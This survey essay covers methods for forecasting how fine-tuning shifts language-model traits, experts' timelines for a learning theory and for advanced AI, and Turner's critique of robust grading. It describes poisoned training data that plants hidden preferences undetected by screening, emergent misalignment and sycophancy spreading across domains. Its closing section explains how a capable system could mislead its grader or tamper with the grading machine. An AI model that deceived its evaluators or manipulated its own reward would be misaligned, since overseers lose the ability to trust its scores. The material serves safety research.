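The number α sets how strongly the data influence the answers. The share of answers that mention pandas is the forecast of how often the model will mention them after fine-tuning. Making the forecast does not change any weights.

The main test used subliminal learning, with filtered number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, the forecast was that 23.2% of answers would mention pandas after fine-tuning. The actual figure was 63.4%. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything in the data, even though GPT-4o's instructions explained that the data might carry hidden signals.

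The results for the smaller Qwen3-14B were more varied:

| Preference hidden in the data | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method forecast the direction correctly in three cases out of four, but always guessing that a hidden preference rises would have done equally well. It did better than that guess on ordinary data with no hidden preference, where it correctly forecast no notable change for everything except New York, for which the preference again collapsed. The forecast direction is therefore somewhat useful as a warning, since it separated most of the biased datasets from the ordinary ones when reading the data could not. But direction alone is not enough to decide whether to go ahead with fine-tuning,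 since a developer willing to accept a model that names Reagan 22% of the time would have ended up with one that almost always names him.

The method is unlikely to get the size right, because its calculation doesn't use the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. The size comes from α, and Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. They describe looking for the largest α at which the model still writes coherently, so the forecast partly measures how much disturbance the model can tolerate. Choosing α this way also favours forecasts of an increase.

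Their forecasts of unsafe answers show why the disturbance matters. The untuned Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of attack prompts. For harmless training data that discussed safety, adding the vector at α = 2 raised this to 47.25%, but subtracting it also raised it, to 48%. The forecast rise is therefore weak evidence about that dataset's effect, and the real rate after fine-tuning was 41.85%. For data without safety topics, only adding the vector had much effect. It gave a forecast of 52.1%, and the real rate was 44.85%.

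The method saves computation. The panda forecast took 449 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning, and 708 seconds instead of 7,371 for Gemma-3-12B. These are small runs, so each forecast saved less than two hours. The saving could be much larger for a big dataset, because four examples gave nearly the same Reagan forecast as 256 (15.6% and 16.6% at α = 1). However, all of those examples carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues expect a mixture of biased and ordinary data to be harder.

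### Persona vectors

An average over the training data mixes everything the data contain. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and co-workers introduced in 2025, isolate a single trait. To get one for flattery, a researcher collects answers that flatter the user and answers to the same questions that don't, and computes

v = average activation on flattering answers − average activation on the others.

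The researcher then measures how far the training answers lie along v (their projection onto v), and does the same for the answers the untuned model would have given. If the training answers average 3 and the model's own answers average 1, the training answers are further towards flattery by a difference of 2. The researcher predicts that datasets with a larger difference will produce more flattering models, and tests this by fine-tuning on each dataset and correlating the difference with the flattery that results.

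*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used persona vectors to make a harder forecast, of how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on another. The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. They fine-tuned four open base models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and tested every resulting model on all 66, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. The score for each value is the change in how often the model sides with it, divided by the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 60% to 80% therefore scores 0.5, and a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5.

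The researchers computed a vector for each value in the untuned model and assumed that training on one value would also strengthen values with similar vectors. The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing the written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so guessing from their names which values go together would probably work badly too.

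A similarity score is the same in both directions, but training on honesty might affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues put the highest correlation such a score could reach at 0.89, so this limitation doesn't explain a correlation of 0.45. The pattern of similarities between persona vectors was much the same in all the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, so a forecaster might be able to measure the vectors in a small model and use the results for a larger one.

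*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also uses a distance inside the model to forecast how widely a behaviour learned under one fixed prompt will spread to other prompts, as in the inoculation experiments. The distance is how far the training prompt moves the model from its default persona. In tests with four behaviours and two models, the behaviour spread less when this distance was larger. The distance can rank training prompts by how widely a behaviour will spread from them, but it doesn't give a calibrated estimate of the spread.

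### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what a single training example contributes. Suppose training has reached weights where the gradient of the average loss is zero, and we then give example z a little extra importance, ε. This adds ε∇L(z) to the gradient, so the weights have to move until the rest of the loss cancels it. The curvature H, a table of how each slope changes when each weight changes, says how far they must move:

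change in weights ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

If f is a behaviour we care about, such as the log-probability of choosing the diamond, then

change in f ≈ −ε ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This first-order estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to ε. For example, if a network with one weight is trained with squared error to match ten numbers, five 2s and five 0s, the best weight is their average, 1. Removing one of the 2s lowers the best weight by 0.111, and the formula gives 0.1. Removing all five lowers it by 1, but the formula gives only 0.5. The error can therefore be negligible for one example but serious for a group, which matters here because a forecast of fine-tuning concerns an entire dataset.

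H has one entry for every pair of weights, or a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. H also usually has no inverse in neural networks, because the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. Researchers can add a small constant to H to make it invertible, but then the answer depends on the constant. The method also assumes that training has brought the gradient to zero, but real training usually stops before then.

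Before fine-tuning there is no fine-tuned model whose curvature we could measure. A forecaster can instead use the untuned model and predict a single SGD step:

change in f ≈ −η ∇f · ∇L(z).

This is the same calculation as in lazy training, and summing it over the dataset should work well if fine-tuning is nearly linear. However, the digit network's ability in the subliminal learning experiments came from a tiny overlap between two gradients, and an error of the same size in an estimated gradient could ruin the forecast. The most practical success with such estimates, reweighting a reward model's training data, required a first training run.

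### From one domain to another

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned to give unsafe advice on one subject will also give it on others. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on the other of these two subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice. They also studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says, by training on legal or medical questions and testing on other fields.

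The rates in the two domains followed a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Under this transformation, written Φ⁻¹, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The relation is

Φ⁻¹(rate in new domain) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in training domain).

If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the forecast for DIY would be 54%, and at 98% it would be 77%. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training moved models along the line but hardly changed the line. These settings therefore reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it.

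To test the relation, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. This is a strict version of R² that penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low. The sycophancy result is less impressive than it looks because sycophancy was about as common in the new domains as in the training domain, so guessing the training-domain rate would probably have done well too.

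For unsafe advice, 7 of the 50 tests had a negative R², meaning the line predicted less accurately than the held-out model's own average would have. The worst case was OLMo-3-7B, trained on sports and tested on cooking, with an error of 14.3 points. When OLMo was trained on sports and tested on medicine, its slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

The line also depends on which layers the developer trains. Updating only the last three layers of Qwen2.5-14B gave a lower slope than full fine-tuning for all ten pairs of domains. This helps limit the spread of bad behaviour, but a line fitted to one training procedure can be wrong for another. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Under one set of grading instructions, 25.4% of a large collection of answers counted as unsafe, while under another only 4.3% did. The straight-line relation held under both.

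Using the line requires two sets of measurements from fine-tuned models. The first comes from other models, trained on the same kind of data and tested in both domains, and is used to estimate α and β. The second is the new model's rate in the training domain, measured after fine-tuning. The method therefore doesn't pass the test at the start of this section. It can save a developer some testing, but not the training run, unless someone finds a way to predict the rate in the training domain as well.

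### Language models as forecasters

A language model can also read a description of an experiment and predict the result. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with more than 5,000 questions. Each asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase one of 16 failures, such as deception or sycophancy, by more than harmless fine-tuning would. The researchers measured each failure with a multiple-choice test of 200 items. The final evaluation used datasets and models that were not used to develop the forecasters, including the five most capable of the 17 models.

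They scored forecasts partly by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure increased than to a random case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The 17 leading language models prompted to forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models due to be fine-tuned scored 0.448 when predicting their own results. These models were weaker than the other forecasters, so the low score may reflect weak forecasting in general, but it is no evidence that a model has special knowledge of how training will change it.

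A more structured forecaster reached 0.801. It combines four numbers:

- how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure, as judged by language models that inspect the data;
- the highest such score for any of the 16 failures, which measures how strongly the dataset pushes towards bad behaviour of some kind;
- how often the untuned model already shows the failure.

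A formula fitted to earlier runs combines these four numbers into a probability of an increase. The probability is about 12% when all four are average. Increasing only the third by one standard deviation raises it to about 61%, a much larger effect than any of the others has. The forecast therefore relies mostly on the tendency of datasets that push hard towards one kind of bad behaviour to cause many kinds, which is known as emergent misalignment.

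Chen and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The structured forecaster scored 0.134. This is a moderate improvement over always forecasting 25%, the approximate share of earlier runs in which the failure increased, which would have scored about 0.174 on the test. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers and asked for a probability, it ranked the cases nearly as well as the structured forecaster, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated and it scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

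Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared language models' forecasts with those from other sources. They fine-tuned three models to show one of 24 traits at a time, using 50 examples per trait, and measured the effect on the other 23. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the trait definitions and the test questions, but none of the results.

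| Source of the forecast | Rank correlation with the measured effects |
|---|---|
| Other models fine-tuned on the same data | 0.71 |
| Instructing the untuned model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training on all the other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples chosen to teach no trait in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
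| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

The third row is the simple baseline, which is hard to beat. It predicts that the model will change as it usually does under fine-tuning, whichever trait the training data show. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to drift back towards how it behaved before its developers turned it into an assistant. Claude's forecasts were the same for all three models, so they could not account for such tendencies.

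Some effects would have been hard to guess. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology suggests. Hunter and colleagues trained each model only once per trait, so they could not separate such effects from random variation between seeds, although chance is a less likely explanation when an effect appears in all three models.

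Forecasting is easier when the model already exists. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a network to read one of a model's chains of reasoning and predict whether the model would give the same answer again. It was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text so, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, a forecaster trained on past results beat a more capable general model that relied on reading. But the training data came from running the finished model many times, which is impossible before the model exists.

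### What each method has to be given

All of these methods start from a pretrained model or from results obtained with one, so they take its concepts as given, and none makes a grade 3 prediction. They attempt a limited form of grade 4, because they predict how often a trait will appear on new inputs, or only whether it will become more common, but not what the model will do on a particular input.

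| What the forecaster needs | Method | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset, or a description of the training | Keyword search; a language model's judgement | Whether a trait will increase |
| The untuned model | Similarity of persona vectors; instructing the model to show the trait | Which other traits will change most |
| The dataset and the untuned model | Average activations; projection onto a persona vector; one-step gradients | Direction of change, and a rough size |
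| Also results from related fine-tuned models | The structured forecaster of Chen and colleagues | Probability that a failure will increase |
| Results from related fine-tuned models, and the new model after fine-tuning | The probit line | Rate of a trait in another domain |

The scores come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but forecasts that used related fine-tuning runs generally did better than forecasts from reading the data. Every method needs someone to name the trait in advance. Chen and colleagues suggest using their third number to predict whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, including kinds nobody has named, but they have not tested this.

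Only the one-step gradient formula follows from the update rule, so it is the closest of these methods to a theory, although it still requires measuring the gradients. Average activations and persona vectors rest on the hypothesis that fine-tuning will move a model's activations towards those of its training data. This is plausible and partly supported by the subliminal learning experiments, but nobody has derived it or shown how far the activations will move. The probit line and the structured forecaster summarise measurements from earlier runs and assume that the next run will be similar.

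For an ordinary fine-tuning run on a familiar kind of model, this assumption may be good enough, and a measured regularity is more useful than a theory that can't yet make numerical predictions. The regularity can also hold to some extent across architectures. Mukherjee and colleagues studied five models, one of which, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer. When they held out each model family in turn, the median R² for unsafe advice was still 0.65.

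A new kind of model may have no close relatives to measure, and nobody can tell from a fitted line where it stops applying. Nobody could see that OLMo's slope was a fraction of the others' until it had been fitted. The structured forecaster had an AUROC of 0.92 on new datasets when the models were familiar, but about 0.80 when the models were new as well. A change in the training method may matter even more. Hunter and colleagues trained models towards the same traits with a reward instead of written examples, and the side effects of the two methods correlated at only 0.42. With a theory, developers could in principle work out which differences between models and training methods matter, and so know before a run that the old measurements no longer apply.

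## Expert judgement and forecasts: can the theory arrive in time?

Turner's doubt depends on how long theorists need and how long we have before somebody builds a system powerful enough for their answer to matter. Experts have published forecasts of both, but the forecasts about theory concern something easier than what Turner described, and the forecasts about AI use several different milestones.

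### What theorists expect within a decade

In 2026, Simon and colleagues listed ten open problems that they expect a theory of learning to solve "in the next decade". The list does not include predicting that a network will contain a named concept. That prediction requires first solving two problems that are on the list, defining what a feature is and describing the structure of natural data. If theorists solve both by 2036, they will be able to state the diamond problem mathematically, but they will still have to solve it.

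The fourteen co-authors have larger hopes for a mature theory, including tools for designing datasets and "rigorous foundations for AI safety work", but give no date for these. They also say that the theory should not try to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be useless. Such a theory could easily leave out a detail like a single agent's preference for diamonds. The ten-year figure is a judgement by people committed to the programme, and they attach no probabilities to it.

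Some of their replies to sceptics also bear on timing. They answer the complaint that people have sought such a theory for decades without success by arguing that deep learning has only recently worked well enough to supply good phenomena to explain, and that many more researchers now study it. They add that major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop. This defends the field fairly, but it also supports Turner's doubt, since he never claimed that the theory was impossible.

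They also agree that explaining large language models will take considerable time. In the near term they hope for "local theories" of parts of the process, such as how to scale training settings. They respond to critics who say a model's high-level behaviour is what matters by comparing their own work to physics, the study of internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. Turner's forecast would require a working connection between all three, because it starts from the physics (an architecture, a corpus and a learning rule) and predicts the psychology (what the network acts on).

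### How one critic changed their mind, and on what

*Quick Paper Review* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Simon and colleagues argue more convincingly that there is some theory than that it is broad or useful. The reviewer complains that the field has mostly explained what researchers already knew. The main practical success is μP, a method for transferring training settings from small models to large ones, and the reviewer thinks engineers could have found it by experiment or with a simple toy model. The reviewer also points out that the theory doesn't address which algorithm a particular network has learned. This objection is more serious for Turner's purposes, because a theory could be very useful to engineers without reaching grade 3.

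The same reviewer soon published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After more reading, the reviewer had realised that μP grew out of earlier work on how signals travel through very wide networks, and was not one person's isolated achievement. At least one tradition in the field had therefore made cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. The reviewer became more optimistic that the field can make progress, but still considered Turner's kind of theory, one of "what particular features get learned", far from established.

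A commenter on the first review concluded instead that the missing part is probably a theory of data, because the existing theory is sophisticated and still connects poorly with the largest language models. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive this in a principled way from the three loss functions. The reviewer replied that the learning procedure must matter too, because a rock given the same data would learn nothing. Simon and colleagues say that a theory of data and a theory of the learning procedure are both necessary. This seems right, and it means waiting for both, since neither is finished.

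Theorists have been too optimistic before. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), by the same reviewer, theorists in early 2016 were cautiously hopeful that they would soon find the sense in which neural networks are simple, and use it to explain why the networks do well on new data. Later that year Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers trained standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels. The networks memorised the labels almost perfectly, and on the smaller of two datasets this took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the true ones. The same architecture and learning rule could therefore generalise or merely memorise, so no measure of simplicity that ignored the data could explain the difference. Today's theorists test their ideas against experiments much more often, which should expose a mistake of this kind sooner but doesn't make their ten-year estimate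 reliable.

### Is learning too complex to predict?

A more basic objection is that no amount of time would be enough. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, agree with Simon and colleagues that nothing about training is hidden, but argue that training is a complex system in the sense used in the natural sciences, and that this limits what anyone can understand about it.

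One of their examples is a rule from population biology:

next x = 4x(1 − x).

Ten steps from 0.51 lead to about 0.530, while ten steps from 0.52 lead to about 0.996. The small initial difference grows large even though the rule is completely known. Training can be similarly sensitive to its data. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which changing one training image by an amount too small to see reversed a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

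Stein and Raidl also point to feedback between weights: each weight's update depends on all the others and then affects their next updates. Researchers therefore seldom find a usable formula for the weights of a realistic network. Instead, they generalise from experiments, with the usual risks of biased designs and findings that nobody can reproduce. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, and that trying to reduce it, other than by building interpretable systems from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

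This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The population rule is a counterexample, because its statistics are exactly predictable even though its path is not. From almost any starting point, x is above 0.9 on about 20% of steps, and a short formula gives that figure. Stein and Raidl allow for this when they suggest that studying training at a coarser level may be promising. Their evidence about starting weights is also less of a problem for a theory than it sounds, because it concerns the probability distribution that engineers choose for drawing the weights, and a theory could take that distribution as an input.

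The 278 city networks, which differed only in seed, are better evidence for their view, though a theory could still forecast proportions. The opacity argument therefore gives reason to expect limits on forecasts about a single network, particularly at grade 4, but much less reason to doubt forecasts of concepts that nearly every network learns, such as the circle of months.

### Steam engines and aeroplanes

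*You Are What You Eat* uses steam engines to argue that trial and error eventually stops being safe, while Simon and colleagues use them to argue that technology often comes before the science that explains it. The historical dates support Simon and colleagues' claim better.

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water from a mine in 1712. The first real theory of heat engines came 112 years later, when Sadi Carnot published his analysis in 1824. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, established thermodynamics as a science around 1850. If we date practical deep learning from 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, a theory that took as long as Carnot's would arrive in 2124.

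Simon and colleagues also mention flight. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and Ludwig Prandtl published a practical theory of wings fifteen years later, in 1918. The same gap counted from 2012 would put a theory of learning in 2027. The choice of precedent changes the forecast by almost a century, so the analogy is weak evidence about when such a theory will arrive.

Simple safeguards made steam boilers safer before there was a theory, and the theory did not prevent disasters where people ignored good practice. In 1803 a high-pressure boiler built by Richard Trevithick exploded at Greenwich and killed several people. Trevithick responded by adding a second safety valve and a lead plug that would melt before the boiler burst, two decades before Carnot published his theory of heat engines. In 1865, well after Clausius's work on thermodynamics, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded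 and more than a thousand people died.

This suggests that AI developers could make real progress on safety without Turner's theory. But boiler makers could learn from each explosion. The case for having a theory beforehand is much stronger if the first serious failure of a very capable AI system might leave nobody able to correct it.

### When transformative systems might arrive

The detailed forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

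The group originally extrapolated time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reported in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) add in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

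They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030.

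The inputs to these forecasts are uncertain. The estimate of the doubling time draws on surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own speed-up, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the employees probably overestimate that speed-up. Brendan Halstead thought the group's model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and lowered his own figure to 60%. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

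In November the group sharply shortened its forecasts in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group warns that it published the November update quickly and may have made modelling errors.

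Others disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at less than 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, he reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This evidence deserves weight because it concerns actual work, but it covers only a few months and largely leaves out Anthropic, the company behind METR's new estimate.

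Broader panels expect a longer wait, partly because they forecast something more demanding. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's estimate, and has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

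The superhuman AI researcher is the more relevant milestone for Turner's question. Once AI systems design their successors, people may have little chance to apply a theory of what those successors will value, even if AI cannot yet replace lawyers and accountants.

### The race as a calculation

A simple model shows how much depends on these dates. Suppose that the theory and the AI milestone each have a constant chance of arriving in any given month, and that neither affects the other. An event with a median wait of m years then has a rate of (ln 2)/m per year. The chance that the theory comes first is its share of the combined rate, which simplifies to

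chance that theory comes first = m_AI / (m_AI + m_theory).

The table uses a median wait of 10 years for the theory, from Simon and colleagues, and 30 years as a reading of "several decades". The waits for AI are rounded and counted from late 2026. The two-year figure is a rough reading of Zvi's comments.

| Source of the AI forecast | Wait for AI | Theory first, if it takes 10 years | Theory first, if it takes 30 years |
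|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | 1 year | 9% | 3% |
| Zvi | 2 years | 17% | 6% |
| Metaculus | 6 years | 38% | 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 24 years | 71% | 44% |

The assumption of constant chances is unrealistic, especially for short waits. It gives the theory a 7% chance of arriving within a year, although theorists haven't yet agreed on what a feature is. Suppose instead that the theory cannot arrive in the first five years, but its overall median wait is still ten years, with a constant chance of arrival after year five. If the median wait for AI is two years, this delay lowers the chance that the theory comes first from 17% to 5%. If the median wait for AI is 24 years, the chance hardly changes.

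The model also treats the theory as a single discovery. If success requires both a theory of learning and a theory of data, each arriving independently with a median wait of ten years, the median wait for both is nearly 18 years. Developers also need time to use a theory. Requiring it to arrive at least two years before the AI milestone reduces the 17% to about 8%, but the 71% only to 67%.

Most of these corrections make the theory less likely to arrive in time, and the ten-year figure was already optimistic because it refers to an easier goal. Turner's doubt looks well founded under the shorter AI forecasts, but the question remains open under the longest one.

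### AI systems as theorists

The two waits are not really independent, since AI systems may do much of the theoretical work. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. About a month later, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

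If AI doubled the speed of theoretical work and nothing else, the 17% in the table would rise to 29%. If it also doubled the speed of AI development, the figure would stay at 17%. The figure rises only if AI speeds up theorists more than it speeds up the people building the next model. AI may do the opposite, because improving a model is a well-defined task with quick feedback, while much of the theorists' difficulty lies in deciding what to prove.

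Formal proof checking doesn't remove that difficulty. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which is precisely stated though still unproved, the claim "this network will contain a diamond concept" has no precise statement yet. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people would still have to judge whether those assumptions describe a real transformer and whether a formal definition of "diamond concept" captures what we meant.

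If an AI system produced a theory that people could not follow, they could still test it by asking the system to forecast which concepts hundreds of new small networks would learn, then training the networks and scoring the forecasts. Accurate forecasts would be strong evidence that the theory works for small networks. They would be weaker evidence that it works for a much larger one, and weaker still if the AI system had an interest in how people used the theory.

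Simon and colleagues think AI alone is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly, and expect human experts to stay involved during a transitional period. They add that a theory people can understand would help them oversee AI systems, unless they trust those systems to police themselves. *Quick Paper Review* calls this reply their weakest. Their forecast does look doubtful after the recent results in mathematics, but their point about oversight is sound. Timing is still a problem, because a system able to finish the theory may be close to the superhuman researcher whose arrival sets the deadline.

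### A slowdown, or a change of architecture

If the median wait is two years for the AI and ten for the theory, stopping AI development for three years while theorists continued would raise the chance that the theory comes first from 17% to 32%. Doubling the theorists' speed would raise it less.

People are at least seriously discussing such a pause. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has called for one until alignment and security are in much better shape. Zvi's *AI #197* covers a second essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on what legislation to pace AI development should contain, and OpenAI's recent decision to allow some form of embedded evaluators. Proposals and monitoring don't give theorists more time by themselves, but they could make a slowdown easier to agree on and enforce.

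A change of architecture could make a theory out of date just as it becomes useful. Simon and colleagues are not very worried about this because different architectures often learn similar things. In their most striking example, two quite different image generators, a transformer and a U-Net, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. But adding a single layer to small modular-addition networks changed their internal solution, and fine-tuning had different side effects when it used rewards instead of written examples. A theory of common concepts would therefore probably survive a change of architecture better than a theory of which concepts guide decisions.

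### Would a partial theory be enough?

Developers may not need everything in Turner's sentence. A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* compares the field today with physics before the Second World War. Physicists could solve the hydrogen atom exactly and had useful approximations for extreme conditions, but they could not explain much of the sun's behaviour. The commenter argues that it would have been a mistake to conclude that they were on the wrong track.

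The reviewer answers that by the 1930s those physicists already knew the important things about the sun. They knew what it was made of and what kinds of remnant a star could leave behind, and had a good idea of where its energy came from. Learning theory has regularities such as scaling laws, but only a rudimentary account of how SGD produces capable systems.

This reply seems right. A partial theory can answer a practical question if it includes the mechanism that matters for that question. If it lacks that mechanism, people who rely on it can be confident in a wrong answer. In the nineteenth century Kelvin calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old, far too young to fit the evidence from biology. Nobody yet knew about nuclear energy, so more work with the same physics would not have corrected the error.

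For AI, a partial theory could be useful even if it only told developers when their earlier measurements no longer apply. Theorists could plausibly develop one sooner than they could predict a diamond concept from scratch, but they would still need to know which mechanism selects between tied solutions.

### Turner's one-year test

Turner was himself betting on partial understanding. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he wrote that he would become more pessimistic if, within about a year (by about December 2023), he had no experimentally verified insights that depended on seeing the loss as a chisel.

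The best candidate from that period is the analysis of the maze network. Experiments confirmed its findings, but the findings described a finished network and did not trace how particular updates had produced its values. Researchers could also have reached them with ordinary interpretability methods, without the chisel metaphor. Turner's criterion requires insights that would not have happened otherwise, so it is doubtful that the analysis meets it.

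Better evidence came later, mostly from other people. The reward-hacking experiments of 2025 showed that the same rewards can produce different values when the training prompt changes. The theorem on subliminal learning, also from 2025, showed that a surprising transfer of traits follows from the update rule. Turner was hoping for results like these, although neither group needed his metaphor. The results took about three years instead of one, and nobody can yet use them to predict a network's values before training it.

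## Comparison with robust grading and other routes to alignment

Developers would have less need to predict a network's values if they could train it to adopt a goal that is safe to pursue. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner mainly argues against one approach of this kind. Developers first build a robust grader, an evaluation that captures what they want so well that only good plans score highly. They then train a system on that evaluation to care only about scoring well. Alignment researchers call finding the right evaluation outer alignment, and getting the system to adopt it inner alignment. In the diamond problem, the grader could be a very careful person who reads each plan and estimates how many diamonds it would produce.

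### Why Turner rejects the plan

A system can care about getting high evaluations for diamonds without caring about diamonds. The two goals lead to the same plans only while making diamonds is the best way the system can find to get a high evaluation. A more capable system can find more ways, and some of them may involve misleading the grader. The developers would then have built a system that looks for errors in the evaluation they rely on.

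How bad this is depends on how the grader's errors are distributed. Suppose a plan's true quality and the grader's error follow bell curves of the same width. If a system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, the grader will overrate that plan by about 2.3 standard deviations, but the plan will also be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average. Searching a million plans raises both figures to about 3.4, so a harder search still finds better plans. Suppose instead that one plan in a million is bad but gets the top mark. A search through 1,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of including such a plan, but a search through ten million almost certainly includes one, and the system will choose it.

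Turner expects errors of the second kind. He is 95% confident that any such grader will give high marks to some plans for reasons unrelated to the grader's purpose, because the number of possible plans is enormous and real tasks have no crisp definition. He adds that nobody knows of a suitable grader for any real-world task, including capturing human values, making diamonds, or even copying one strawberry and doing nothing else. The strawberry task should have been much easier if the complexity of the goal were the problem, so Turner concludes that robust grading itself is difficult. This inference is reasonable, but researchers found the failures by proposing graders and thinking of ways around them, without a superintelligent planner to test.

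A grader also must run on a physical machine, and a capable system could raise its score by altering the machine. Penalties for tampering may not prevent this if the system optimizes its long-run average score. Suppose honest work scores 100 a day. A system that incurs a penalty of 1,000 a day for ten days, then makes the machine report a million a day for the next 990, averages about 990,000 a day over the 1,000 days.

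Paul Christiano, whose description of the plan Turner discusses, commented on a draft that, in the situations the system can reach, the reward only has to track what people want closely enough that the system can't predict where the two differ. This is much easier to achieve than a perfect grader, though it gets harder as the system gets better at predicting.

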